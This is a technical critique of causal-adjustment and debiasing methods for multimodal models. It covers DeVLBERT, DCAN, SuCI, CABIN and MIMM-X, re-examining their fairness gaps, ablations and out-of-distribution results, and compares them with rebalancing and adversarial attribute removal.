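The original comparison between DeVLBERT and ViLBERT was uneven. DeVLBERT trained for 24 passes through the data, and ViLBERT for 10. The second half of DeVLBERT's training also hid more of each image, which makes the training task harder. The DeVLBERT results came from the version that did best on the validation data, while the ViLBERT results came from the final version.

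Cornille and colleagues retrained both models five times each under the same conditions. They also trained two variants of DeVLBERT once each, one without the frequencies P(z) and one with frequencies that depend on the object or word the model is predicting. The second variant's weighting is close to the one that back-door adjustment is supposed to eliminate.

In the table, retrieval is the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

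| Model | Image retrieval | Retrieval without further training | Answering questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, as published | 58.2 | 31.9 | 70.9 |
| DeVLBERT, as published | 61.6 | 36.0 | 71.5 |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.1 ± 0.6 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 0.4 |
| DeVLBERT, retrained | 61.1 ± 1.0 | 35.2 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 0.1 |
| DeVLBERT without P(z) | 61.1 | 34.1 | 70.8 |
| DeVLBERT with dependent frequencies | 63.7 | 32.4 | 70.3 |

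The published lead of 3.4 points in image retrieval became a deficit of about 1 point, mainly because ViLBERT improved with longer training. In retrieval without further training, the lead shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0, which is within the variation between runs. Only the lead in question answering remained, at 0.6 points. That is about three times its standard error, so the dictionary may have a small real benefit there. The replication was inexact because some of the web images had disappeared, leaving the researchers with 2.9 million image-caption pairs, compared with the developers' 3.1 million.

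Neither variant was consistently worse than the retrained DeVLBERT. The variant with dependent frequencies scored best in image retrieval and worst in the other two tasks. Each variant was run only once, so small differences are inconclusive, but the results give no sign that the dictionary's usefulness comes from the weighting required by the back-door formula.

Cornille and colleagues then tested whether the model's attention picked out real causes. DeVLBERT recognises 1,600 kinds of object, which form 2.56 million ordered pairs. The researchers selected 1,000 pairs that often appear together and asked five crowd workers per pair whether the presence of the first object causes the presence of the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. They kept the 595 pairs on which at least four workers agreed. For example, most workers said that the presence of a shirt causes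 the presence of a sleeve.

A model that finds causes should give them more attention than consequences or objects that merely appear in the same scenes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a random ranking scored about 0.70. The retrained DeVLBERT averaged 0.81 and the variant without P(z) scored 0.80, so both contained some information about causes. The variant with dependent frequencies scored 0.65 and a trained copy of DeVLBERT released by its developers scored 0.68, both slightly worse than random.

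This released copy gave more than 90% of its attention to a single dictionary entry, "butter knife", for each of the ten most common objects, including men, trees and the sky. Yet it scored 37.4 in retrieval without further training, higher than the retrained models' averages, and performed about as well as them on the other tasks. Its performance evidently did not depend on finding plausible confounders. The retrained model's top entries were hardly more plausible, as it gave the most attention to "key" for "man".

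The crowd workers' answers are only a substitute for real interventions, and the test covers only some pairs of objects. But it does test whether the module does what it is named for, which an ordinary ablation does not.

### A more informative ablation

An experiment to test the causal explanation of BACL should vary the strength of the link between demographics and the label, as well as whether the module is used. DMSP suits this because researchers can choose the proportions of each group. They could draw equal-sized training samples in which gender has no link, a moderate link or a strong link with a trait, then test every model on data with the same link as in training, with no link, and with the link reversed. If BACL removes a gender shortcut, its benefit on the test data with no link should be near zero when the training data also have no link, and should grow as the training link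 gets stronger. If the benefit were the same at every strength, it would have to come from something other than removing the shortcut.

The experiment also needs several versions of the module.

| Version compared with the full module | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| No BACL | The module's total effect |
| A dictionary of groups that all have the same mix of ages and genders | The value of sorting people by age and gender |
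| The same average vector for every clip | The value of choosing entries to suit the clip |
| An ordinary layer with as many learned weights | The value of a dictionary over extra capacity |

Random placebo groups would have nearly identical averages, so their entries would vary less than the real ones, besides not representing age and gender. Researchers could instead group clips by lighting or camera distance, then adjust the groups until each had the same mix of ages and genders. The entries would then be distinct but carry little information about the speaker's age or gender.

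Training each of the five versions of BACL with and without FACL would show how the two modules interact. Repeating this for three training links and 10 seeds takes 300 training runs, which is practical because only DCAN's smaller layers need training.

Each version should get the same number of tuning attempts on the validation data. Krishnamachari advises choosing the main score in advance and reporting a confidence interval for the difference between versions rather than a separate interval for each. Researchers should treat each speaker as one observation when calculating the interval, because clips of the same person are not independent and counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

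The researchers should also run the probes and input edits suggested earlier to check directly whether BACL changes the model's use of demographic information. They could compare the attention weights with each speaker's recorded group to see whether the weights for clips of girls fall mostly on the entries for girls.

Xu and colleagues have carried out part of such a design. They trained five models on MOSI, with and without SuCI, and tested them on MOSEI, a larger dataset with the same kind of labels. SuCI raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points on MOSEI, compared with 1.0 on MOSI's own test set. The causal explanation predicts this larger gain on unfamiliar data. When they trained on MOSEI instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.2 points on MOSI and 1.1 on MOSEI. They did not test the clustered dictionary or the version without P(z) across datasets, so a regularizing effect could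 also explain these gains.

For BACL, comparing the real dictionary with the placebo-group dictionary would show why the module helps. If both helped equally on data without a gender link, the module would be a useful regularizer that doesn't need demographic labels. If the real dictionary helped more, and its advantage grew with the strength of the gender link in the training data, the improvement would come from how the module handles gender.

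## Fairness scores and accuracy on unfamiliar groups

As further evidence that DCAN relies less on age, gender and race than its competitors do, Zhu and colleagues compare its average predictions for different demographic groups and test it on groups that were rare or absent in its training data. Neither analysis includes a version of DCAN without BACL or FACL, so even a clear success would not show that the causal modules were responsible.

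### Two fairness gaps

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions:

DP = |E[Ŷ | A = a] − E[Ŷ | A = b]|.

Ŷ is the predicted score, A is the attribute, and E[Ŷ | A = a] is the average prediction for people in group a. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose label Y is at least τ, a threshold for a "high" label:

EO = |E[Ŷ | Y ≥ τ, A = a] − E[Ŷ | Y ≥ τ, A = b]|.

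If the predictions are simply "high" or "low", the equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' detection rates.

Suppose a model predicts extraversion for eight people.

| | Labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Four women | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Four men | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |

The average prediction is 0.65 for the women and 0.50 for the men, so the parity gap is 0.15. With τ = 0.6, two women and one man have high labels. The two women's predictions average 0.70 and the man's is 0.60, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10.

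The next table compares this model with three alternatives. One of them moves every prediction halfway towards the overall average of 0.575.

| Predictions | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Original model, squeezed halfway to its average | 0.891 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Always the average label | 0.863 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect predictions | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

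### Ways to shrink a gap

Squeezing halves both gaps but does not make the model any less dependent on gender. In general, if m is the average prediction and the new predictions are

Ŷ′ = m + k(Ŷ − m),

both gaps are multiplied by k. The model still ranks the eight people in the same order, for the same reasons. In the extreme case, a constant guess has no gap at all. On CFI-V2 such a guess scores 0.881, only 0.04 below DCAN, so a model can get a perfect fairness score there at what looks like a small cost in accuracy.

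A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a correction that sets decision thresholds to equalise error rates between groups. The correction lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off group.

Both formulas use absolute values, so they also hide a change in which group is at a disadvantage. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested classifiers on deliberately altered inputs while tightening a limit on the parity gap between men and women. In a small neural network, the difference in detection rates went from 8.74 percentage points in favor of one gender to 8.70 in favor of the other. Reported as an absolute value, the equal opportunity gap would seem almost unchanged.

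Measuring parity gaps separately for age and gender can miss a shortcut that combines them. For example, a model could give young women and older men a score of 0.6, and older women and young men a score of 0.4. If the four groups are the same size, the parity gap is zero for both age and gender, even though the scores depend only on those two attributes. Such a shortcut is plausible for CFI-V2, where age affected the interview ratings of women and men differently.

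### When the groups differ in their labels

The perfect predictions in the table have a parity gap of 0.10 because the women's labels are higher on average. They also have an equal opportunity gap, because the two women above the threshold have a higher average label (0.75) than the one man above it (0.70). We should therefore not expect a model without a shortcut to have gaps of zero.

The earlier gesture example shows the same thing with high and low labels. The gesture-only rule predicts a high label for 62% of the women and 38% of the men, a parity gap of 24 points, even though it ignores gender. Its equal opportunity gap is zero because, in each group, it predicts a high label for 70% of the people who have one. The gender rule has a gap of 100 points on both measures. The equal opportunity gap therefore separates the two rules correctly, while requiring parity would rule out both.

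Forcing the parity gap to zero has a minimum cost in accuracy when the labels differ. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that if the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, then

error in group a + error in group b ≥ |average label in a − average label in b|,

where the errors are mean absolute errors. The reason is simple. If both groups have the average prediction m, each group's error is at least the distance from m to its own average label, and m cannot be close to two averages that are far apart. Among Caucasian speakers in CFI-V2, women average 0.51 for extraversion and men 0.44, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.07. DCAN's average error for extraversion is about 0.08 for a single person, so this bound would not yet constrain it.

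The bound is more restrictive for high and low labels. According to *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), a model that satisfies parity must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates on at least one group. In the gesture example, 80% of women and 20% of men have a high label, so any such model would have an error rate of at least 30% on at least one gender.

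Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give the cost relative to the best possible predictor. If a model does not receive the group as an input, removing the difference in average predictions adds at least

p₀ p₁ Δ² / R²

to its mean squared error. Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the gap that the best model predicts, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. For two equal groups, a gap of 0.07 and features that reveal gender perfectly, the cost is 0.25 × 0.0049, or about 0.0012. That is roughly a tenth of DCAN's squared error on CFI-V2. For the same predicted gap, the cost is higher if the features reveal gender poorly, because the model has to make larger corrections based on a weaker signal.

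Hounzinhin and colleagues study software tutors, where eliminating the gap in predicted success between groups can do harm. If one group of students really is behind, a model that predicts equal success for both groups will overestimate that group's chances. A tutor that offers help when predicted success is low will then offer less help to the students who need it. In a network that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, erasing group information from the internal features left most of the gap in place. Correcting the predictions directly removed the gap but raised their mean squared error by 0.021 on average.

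The labels in CFI-V2, however, record viewers' impressions. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* found, for example, that in pairs of an Asian and an African-American woman, viewers judged the Asian woman more open 54.5% of the time, and she had the higher final score in 64.5% of the pairs. An employer has no reason to want a model that preserves such a difference, even if removing it lowers accuracy on these labels. The equal opportunity gap doesn't solve this problem, because the same labels determine who counts as highly open.

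### DCAN's fairness results

DCAN has the smallest overall gaps of the ten models that Zhu and colleagues compared.

| Overall gap | Best competitor | DCAN | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI-V2, demographic parity | 0.2157 (PMGRT) | 0.1985 | 7.97% |
| CFI-V2, equal opportunity | 0.2025 (PMGRT) | 0.1892 | 6.57% |
| DMSP, demographic parity | 0.0653 (CNN-LSTM) | 0.0522 | 20.06% |
| DMSP, equal opportunity | 0.0767 (CNN-LSTM) | 0.0649 | 15.38% |

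The last column shows the percentage improvements reported in the paper's abstract. In absolute terms, each gap fell by 0.012 to 0.017.

Most of DCAN's improvement in parity over PMGRT on CFI-V2 was in age. The age gap fell from 0.3937 to 0.3521, the gender gap from 0.0702 to 0.0584 and the race gap from 0.1831 to 0.1750. But PMGRT, which has no module for confounders, also had a much smaller age gap than the other competitors, whose gaps ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. Ordinary differences between networks can evidently change the age gap far more than switching from PMGRT to DCAN did.

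It is not clear what the age figures measure. The formula compares two groups, but CFI-V2 has eight age groups, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain which ones they compared or how they combined them. The figures are also too large to be differences between average scores. CNN-LSTM has an age gap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, although most labels lie near the middle of that scale and the model's average error is below 0.09. On DMSP, a gap of exactly 0.2500 appears four times across three models. One explanation is that the researchers first turned the scores into "high" and "low" predictions. A gap of 1 on one of the four traits and 0 on the other three would then average to exactly 0.25.

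The gender figures fit this explanation too. The average labels of women and men in CFI-V2 differ by about 0.03 per trait, as estimated from the correlations that Escalante and colleagues report. DCAN's gender gap of 0.058 is nearly twice that. If the labels are instead split into above and below average, the gap between women and men would be about 8 percentage points per trait, somewhat larger than DCAN's.

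If the figures are based on high and low predictions, the age gaps are also very imprecise. Escalante and colleagues found that people aged 14 to 18 or over 60 make up 3.5% of the data, which suggests they appear in about 70 of the 2,000 test clips. If one of these groups has 35 clips, a difference of 0.04 in the gap amounts to one or two clips per trait.

If the gaps are differences between average scores, DCAN may have reduced them partly by predicting scores in a narrower range. The ratio of a model's concordance correlation to its ordinary correlation indicates how widely its predictions are spread relative to the labels, provided the two have the same average. By this estimate, DCAN's predictions are spread about 77% as widely as the labels, and PMGRT's about 80%. This difference alone would make DCAN's gaps about 4% smaller than PMGRT's, which is half of the reported 8% fall in the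 parity gap.

The table of results also contains errors. Two competitors, both versions of the ResNet18 network, have identical values in all six fairness columns for DMSP, even though their accuracies differ (0.818 and 0.862). Every competitor's overall gap is the sum of its gaps for individual attributes divided by three. This is correct for CFI-V2, which has three attributes, but DMSP has only two, so the competitors' overall gaps on DMSP are a third too small. DCAN's overall gaps do not match its individual gaps on either dataset. On CFI-V2, its three equal opportunity gaps average 0.161, not 0.189, which would make the improvement over PMGRT 21% instead of 6.57%. On DMSP, the two parity gaps average 0.071 for DCAN and 0.098 for CNN-LSTM, an improvement of 27% instead of 20.06%. The errors in the overall figures understate DCAN's advantage, but they also make small differences anywhere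 in the table hard to rely on.

### DCAN on unfamiliar groups

A test on unfamiliar groups can show whether a model still works when the people change, but it directly tests for a demographic shortcut like the gender rule only if the spurious correlation changes too. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of shift, including a spurious correlation that is present in training but not in the test data, an attribute that is unevenly represented, and an attribute value that is missing from the training data.

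Zhu and colleagues compared DCAN with PMGRT on five such tests.

| Test | DCAN | PMGRT |
|---|---|---|
| CFI-V2, ordinary | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| CFI-V2, trained on the majority age group, tested on a minority one | 0.937 | 0.919 |
| CFI-V2, trained on both genders, tested on one | 0.933 | 0.914 |
| CFI-V2, trained on Caucasian speakers, tested on Asian ones | 0.932 | 0.919 |
| DMSP, ordinary | 0.929 | 0.898 |
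| DMSP, age split | 0.926 | 0.907 |
| DMSP, trained on males, tested on females | 0.939 | 0.906 |

DCAN's lead over PMGRT on CFI-V2 grows from 0.001 on the ordinary test to between 0.013 and 0.019 on the splits that test unfamiliar groups. If PMGRT had relied on a demographic shortcut that no longer worked, its score should have dropped, but it fell by only 0.001 on the age and ethnicity splits and by 0.006 on the gender split. The lead grew mainly because DCAN did better on unfamiliar groups than on familiar ones, which removing a shortcut does not readily explain.

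On DMSP, PMGRT scored higher on both splits than on the ordinary test. DCAN's lead over PMGRT shrank from 0.031 to 0.019 on the age split and hardly changed on the gender split, where it was 0.033. PMGRT is also a weak baseline there, since four of the nine competing models scored higher on the ordinary test. The best of them, MM-ResVGG, scored 0.917, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on the splits.

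Scores from different test groups are hard to compare, however, because some groups are easier to predict. If the labels of a minority age group had a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.15, a constant guess would score about 0.90 instead of 0.88. DCAN could then score higher without having learned more, and PMGRT's steady score would mean that it beat a constant guess by less. Reporting R², or the score of a constant guess, for each split would show whether this happened.

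The rise is even more puzzling because the age and ethnicity splits should also prevent both models from recognising speakers from training. On the ordinary test, 84% of the clips share a source video with a training clip. A speaker's age group and ethnicity do not change within a video, so these splits should put nearly all clips of a person on the same side of the split. If recognising speakers had been helping the models, their scores should fall.

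What each split can show about shortcuts is limited:

- With only male students in the training data, gender is the same for everyone, so a model cannot learn to associate it with a trait. The gender split on DMSP tests whether signs of personality learned from boys also work for girls. Zhu and colleagues point out that DCAN's lead was largest for thinking or feeling, a trait prone to gender stereotypes, but the model had no opportunity to learn those stereotypes from a contrast between boys and girls.
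- The ethnicity split has the same limitation, and there was little association to learn anyway. In CFI-V2, the correlation between being Asian and each of the five traits is at most 0.04. African-American speakers would have been a better choice for the test group, because their labels differ more from those of Caucasian speakers and they appear in more clips.
- Testing on one gender after training on both does not break the link between gender and the label. A model that adds a little to every woman's extraversion score will still be right about women on average. If a researcher tested the same model on women and on men separately, the two accuracies, weighted by group size, would average to exactly its ordinary accuracy.
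- The age split comes closest to testing a learned association, if the majority group covers a range of ages. A model could then have learned a trend with age that does not continue in the minority group.

BACL cannot work as intended on some of these splits. If all training clips show male students, its dictionary has no entries based on female students, so averaging over its entries cannot balance the two genders. DCAN's lead of 0.033 on that split therefore did not come from adjusting for gender.

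### SuCI on a different dataset

The cross-dataset tests of SuCI from the previous section are more informative because Xu and colleagues ran each model with and without the module. The table gives the average accuracy of their five sentiment models.

| Test data | Training data | Without SuCI | With SuCI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | MOSI | 83.1% | 84.1% | 1.0 |
| MOSI | MOSEI | 81.4% | 82.6% | 1.2 |
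| MOSEI | MOSEI | 83.4% | 84.4% | 1.1 |
| MOSEI | MOSI | 78.7% | 80.7% | 2.0 |

Unlike PMGRT, these models got worse on unfamiliar data. On the MOSEI test set, models trained on MOSI were 4.6 points less accurate than models trained on MOSEI. SuCI reduced the difference to 3.7 points, recovering about a fifth of the loss. For models trained on MOSEI and tested on MOSI, it reduced the loss only from 1.8 to 1.5 points.

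Dataset size may explain the uneven gains. MOSI has 89 speakers and 1,284 training clips, while MOSEI has about 1,000 speakers and 16,326 training clips. A model trained on few people is more likely to mistake their habits for signs of sentiment, so a module that corrects for speakers should help it most. Xu and colleagues expect the opposite on ordinary tests, arguing that SuCI benefits from MOSEI's greater variety of speakers, but the gains on those tests were nearly the same (1.0 and 1.1 points).

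SuCI's gains also varied between models. On the transfer from MOSI to MOSEI, it added 2.9 points to MMIM but only 1.0 to Self-MM. Xu and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

Moving to another dataset changes the speakers and may also change the topics, the recording conditions and the mix of positive and negative clips. The ordinary tests keep clips from the same video together, so their speakers are mostly new to the model too. The additional gain on the transfer to MOSEI may therefore come from greater robustness to new topics or recordings. The experiment does not specifically test the effects of age or gender, which SuCI does not use.

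### Removing gender directions from CLIP

CABIN, which Pang and colleagues presented at IJCAI 2025, also combines back-door adjustment with fairness scores. It corrects CLIP, the image and text encoder that DCAN uses, without retraining it. A small network trained on 10 million captioned images converts the vectors for pairs of text descriptions into image vectors, and CABIN uses these to derive a direction that represents gender.

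CABIN then deletes this direction from the vector of each picture. For a single direction u of length 1, the corrected vector is

φ̃ = φ − (φ·u)u,

where φ is the original vector. If gender is the first number in a vector (0.3, 0.8), for example, the result is (0, 0.8).

The last step is meant to be the back-door adjustment, a weighted average over the demographic categories a:

Σ_a P(Y | φ̃, a) P(a).

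Pang and colleagues calculate P(Y | φ̃, a) from the corrected picture and the text prompts, without using a, so it is the same for every category. Since the weights P(a) add up to 1, averaging over the categories gives P(Y | φ̃). The adjustment therefore doesn't change the prediction, and any improvement comes from deleting the directions.

To measure bias, Pang and colleagues select the pictures for which CLIP finds a close match among the text prompts. They compare each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset. The skew is the logarithm of the first share divided by the second, and MaxSkew is the skew of the most over-represented group. A MaxSkew of 0.35 means that this group appears about 1.4 times as often among the selected pictures as it would without bias.

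The table shows results for one version of CLIP on FACET, a dataset of people in various occupations. DeAR and SFID are earlier correction methods that do not use causal adjustment.

| | CLIP | DeAR | SFID | CABIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew, gender | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MaxSkew, race | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MaxSkew, age | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 52.2% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 51.8% |

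CABIN reduced the skew considerably in all these cases, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.5. DeAR did better for gender on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, where the same version of CLIP had a MaxSkew of 0.22 with DeAR and 0.25 with CABIN.

Pang and colleagues measured skew on six datasets. They learned the directions from general captions, not from collections of faces, so the results are good evidence that the correction works on different kinds of pictures. The results do not show that CLIP recognises occupations more accurately when gender is misleading. Skew depends only on who gets a confident match, so it would also fall if CLIP gave the favoured group lower confidence scores, whether or not its matches were correct. To test for a shortcut, researchers would need to measure accuracy before and after the correction, comparing pictures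 that fit the usual link between gender and occupation with pictures that contradict it, such as those of male nurses and female mechanics.

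## Balancing, matching and attribute removal as alternatives

CABIN reduced CLIP's demographic skew by deleting a direction from its features, which requires neither a confounder dictionary nor an average over groups. Researchers can also avoid both by changing the training data so that age or gender no longer predicts the label, training a network to discard the attribute or store it separately, or distorting the images until the attribute is hard to recognise.

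### Changing the training data

Rebalancing breaks the link between attribute and label before training. In the gesture example, 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have a high extraversion label. Matching pairs each person with someone of the same gender and the opposite label, and drops everyone who has no partner. This leaves 20 high and 20 low labels for each gender, so only 80 of the 200 people remain. Oversampling keeps everyone and repeats examples from the rarer combinations of gender and label until all four combinations have 80.

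Reweighting uses each person once but gives more weight to rare combinations. In the earlier example from *Causal bootstrapping*, a woman with a low label counted four times as much as a woman with a high one. The standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. The effective size in this example is 128 people, so reweighting wastes less data than matching.

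These methods require a record of each person's attribute and at least some people in every combination of attribute and label. They also assume that the people in a rare combination are typical of that combination, because 20 women with low labels now represent half of all women.

Balancing does not correct biased labels. If viewers rate women as more extraverted than men who behave the same way, the women with high labels will on average behave less expressively than the men with high labels. A model trained on equal numbers of each can still learn to give women higher scores for the same behaviour.

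### The brain-scan experiment

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) compared rebalancing with a more elaborate remedy. Their models had to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57, so age was the label. The misleading cues were the person's sex and the source of the scan, either the German National Cohort or UK Biobank. The researchers selected 2,896 training scans so that 90% of each age group was of one sex and 90% came from one source. They tested the models with these links intact, absent and reversed.

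| Accuracy | Links intact | No links | Links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Rebalanced training data | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| MIMM (handles one cue at a time) | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Benchmark inflation accounts for 26 points of the plain model's score, and the model does much worse than guessing when the links are reversed. Its results resemble those of a model that recognises age, sex and source perfectly and chooses the age group that at least two of them indicate. If the two links are independent, such a model would be right 99% of the time with the links intact, 75% without them and 19% with them reversed.

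MIMM-X divides the network's features into three equal parts, one each for age, sex and source. A classifier learns to predict each property from its own part. A further network estimates the mutual information between the age part and the other two, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero if they are independent. Training minimises

γ₀L_age + γ₁L_sex + γ₂L_source + λ I(f_age; f_sex, f_source),

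where each L is a prediction error, each f is a part of the features and I is the estimated mutual information. The weights γ are larger for tasks with above-average errors, so that sex and source, which are easier to recognise, do not dominate training. MIMM-X also learns how much weight to give the features for each cue.

Both remedies removed most of the inflation. On scans without the links, rebalancing was 4.7 points more accurate than MIMM-X, a difference of about 83 of the 1,760 scans. With the links reversed, MIMM-X was 0.9 points more accurate, or about 5 of 538 scans. Fay and colleagues favour MIMM-X because its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points between the first and last tests, compared with 9.9 for rebalancing. A small fall shows that a model does not depend on the links, but it does not show that the model is accurate, since random guessing would produce no fall. The rebalanced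 model is better for predicting a person's age group in a population without the links.

The rebalanced model also used MIMM-X's two weighting schemes, so its scores do not show the effect of rebalancing alone. The paper gives no measure of variation between training runs. It is also unclear where the additional training scans came from. Rebalancing enlarged the training set by 224.3%, which is almost exactly what oversampling would require. If the links to sex and source are independent, 81% of each age group has both the usual sex and the usual source, and bringing all four combinations up to that size multiplies the data by 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, a 224% increase. With oversampling, the rarest combination would contain about 14 different scans per age group, each repeated some 80 times. If the researchers instead drew new scans from the two studies, the rebalanced model was trained on scans that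 the other models did not have.

### Tuning the elaborate remedy

MIMM-X worked only with both weighting schemes in place.

| Version of MIMM-X | Links intact | No links | Links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 46.3% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| With learned weights for the cues | 94.2% | 69.0% | 33.2% |
| With error-based weights γ | 85.6% | 79.8% | 74.2% |
| With both | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

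The penalty alone left the model close to guessing. One likely reason is that the penalty conflicts with the task. Age and sex are linked in the training data, so a perfect age feature would predict sex correctly 90% of the time. No feature can be both accurate about age and independent of sex in such data, so the result depends on how the training balances the two aims. Requiring independence only within each age group would avoid the conflict. Veitch and colleagues derive this condition for labels that cause the input. Rebalancing also avoids the conflict, because age and sex are unrelated in the balanced data.

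Developers normally choose between versions by their scores on a validation set from the same source as the training data. That would have been a mistake here, because the version that scored highest with the links intact (94.2%) scored lowest with them reversed. Choosing well requires validation data without the links, and collecting it means finding people in the rare combinations, which rebalancing also requires.

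Fay and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays, with effusion as the label. They linked effusion to both sex and age in one experiment, and only to sex in another, where they left age and other lung diseases as they naturally occurred.

| Accuracy | Plain model | Rebalanced | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age linked: links intact | 82.6% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| No links | 64.0% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
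| Links reversed | 42.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Only sex linked: link intact | 85.4% | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| No link | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Link reversed | 57.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

In the first experiment, MIMM-X and rebalancing performed equally well except when the links were intact, where MIMM-X did better. Its score fell 16 points when the links were reversed, compared with 7 for rebalancing, so by the researchers' own criterion it relied more on the shortcut. In the second experiment, neither remedy was much more accurate than the plain model on data without a link. About as many patients fit the shortcut as contradict it in such data, so the shortcut's benefits and harms nearly cancelled out, and removing it mostly changed which patients the model got wrong.

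Across the three experiments, the simple remedy performed about as well as the elaborate one, or better. According to Fay and colleagues, its main drawback is that it requires a larger training set. Reweighting could in principle achieve the same balance without enlarging it.

### When rebalancing is impossible

Rebalancing fails when the training data lack a combination of age and sex. If every older person in the data were a man and every younger person a woman, there would be no older women or younger men to repeat or give more weight. A penalty on sex information would not solve this problem either, because any feature that predicted age would predict sex equally well, so removing the sex information would also remove the age information. Researchers would need new data or outside knowledge about which features are signs of age.

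A more common difficulty is that some combinations have very few people. The demographic labels in CFI-V2 form up to 48 groups, so dividing the scores into just "high" and "low" would give up to 96 combinations. Some would be empty, and others would contain clips of only one or two speakers, whom the model would learn to recognise if those clips were oversampled. Dropping people also has drawbacks, as Hu and colleagues found with depression. MIMM-X estimates one dependence value for all the cues together, so it does not need people in every combination. This could be an advantage with many attributes, although the experiments included at most three.

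Rebalancing and MIMM-X can't be used if nobody recorded the attribute. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that using their method requires knowing the cues in advance.

### Adversarial removal

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the attribute from the main network's features. The main network is trained to predict the label while increasing the adversary's error. Brown and colleagues used this method in their shortcut test to reduce the age information in some models. A conditional version hides the attribute only among people with the same label, which avoids the conflict described above for MIMM-X.

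An adversary's failure to predict age or gender is weak evidence that the information has been removed. The adversary may be too simple or undertrained, and a new probe can sometimes recover what it missed.

Before DCAN, Yan, Huang and Soleymani (2020) tried both balancing and adversarial training on the First Impressions data. In *Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment*, they found that each reduced bias in the predictions without much loss of accuracy. DCAN can therefore be called the first of its kind only for its causal approach. Zhu and colleagues' comparison would also be more informative if it included these two methods, because a balanced or adversarially trained version of PMGRT might match DCAN's fairness gaps.

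### Corrected at one hospital, tested at others

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether such corrections still work on data from other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO (which gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors) and two forms of adversarial removal. They tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

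At the original hospital, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping AUC similar.

The models that were fair in Boston were often not the fair ones elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the other collections. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Five were negative, and three more were between 0 and 0.5. AUC was much more consistent, and models that did well on it in Boston tended to do well elsewhere.

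A model trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at nearly the same rate on Stanford X-rays. On the Boston X-rays, this rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Tests at Stanford could not have revealed this gap.

Yang and colleagues then compared several rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They considered models with an AUC close to the best and tested the rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal had the smallest average gap on the outside data. This is the best evidence for removing the attribute instead of only balancing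 the data. A correction that suits one hospital's mix of patients may not suit another's, which matters less when the model's features contain little information about age.

The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹⁴ for the first comparison, overstate the certainty of this finding. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a p-value that small, so the test apparently treated 1,000 random resamplings of the results as separate observations. The finding is also about gaps between groups, so it does not show that the models with the least demographic information were the most accurate elsewhere.

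### MOSCARD

*MOSCARD* (Pi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial-style removal to a multimodal medical model, which predicts major cardiac events from a chest X-ray and an electrocardiogram (ECG). It treats age and gender as confounders. In the first stage, each input has its own encoder, and a "confusion loss" pushes that encoder's predictions of age and gender towards equal probabilities for every group. In the second stage, the model combines the two inputs, using the ECG to guide which parts of the X-ray get attention. Extra outputs for what the paper calls causal factors, such as the patient's other illnesses, are meant to teach the model how those illnesses lead to cardiac events.

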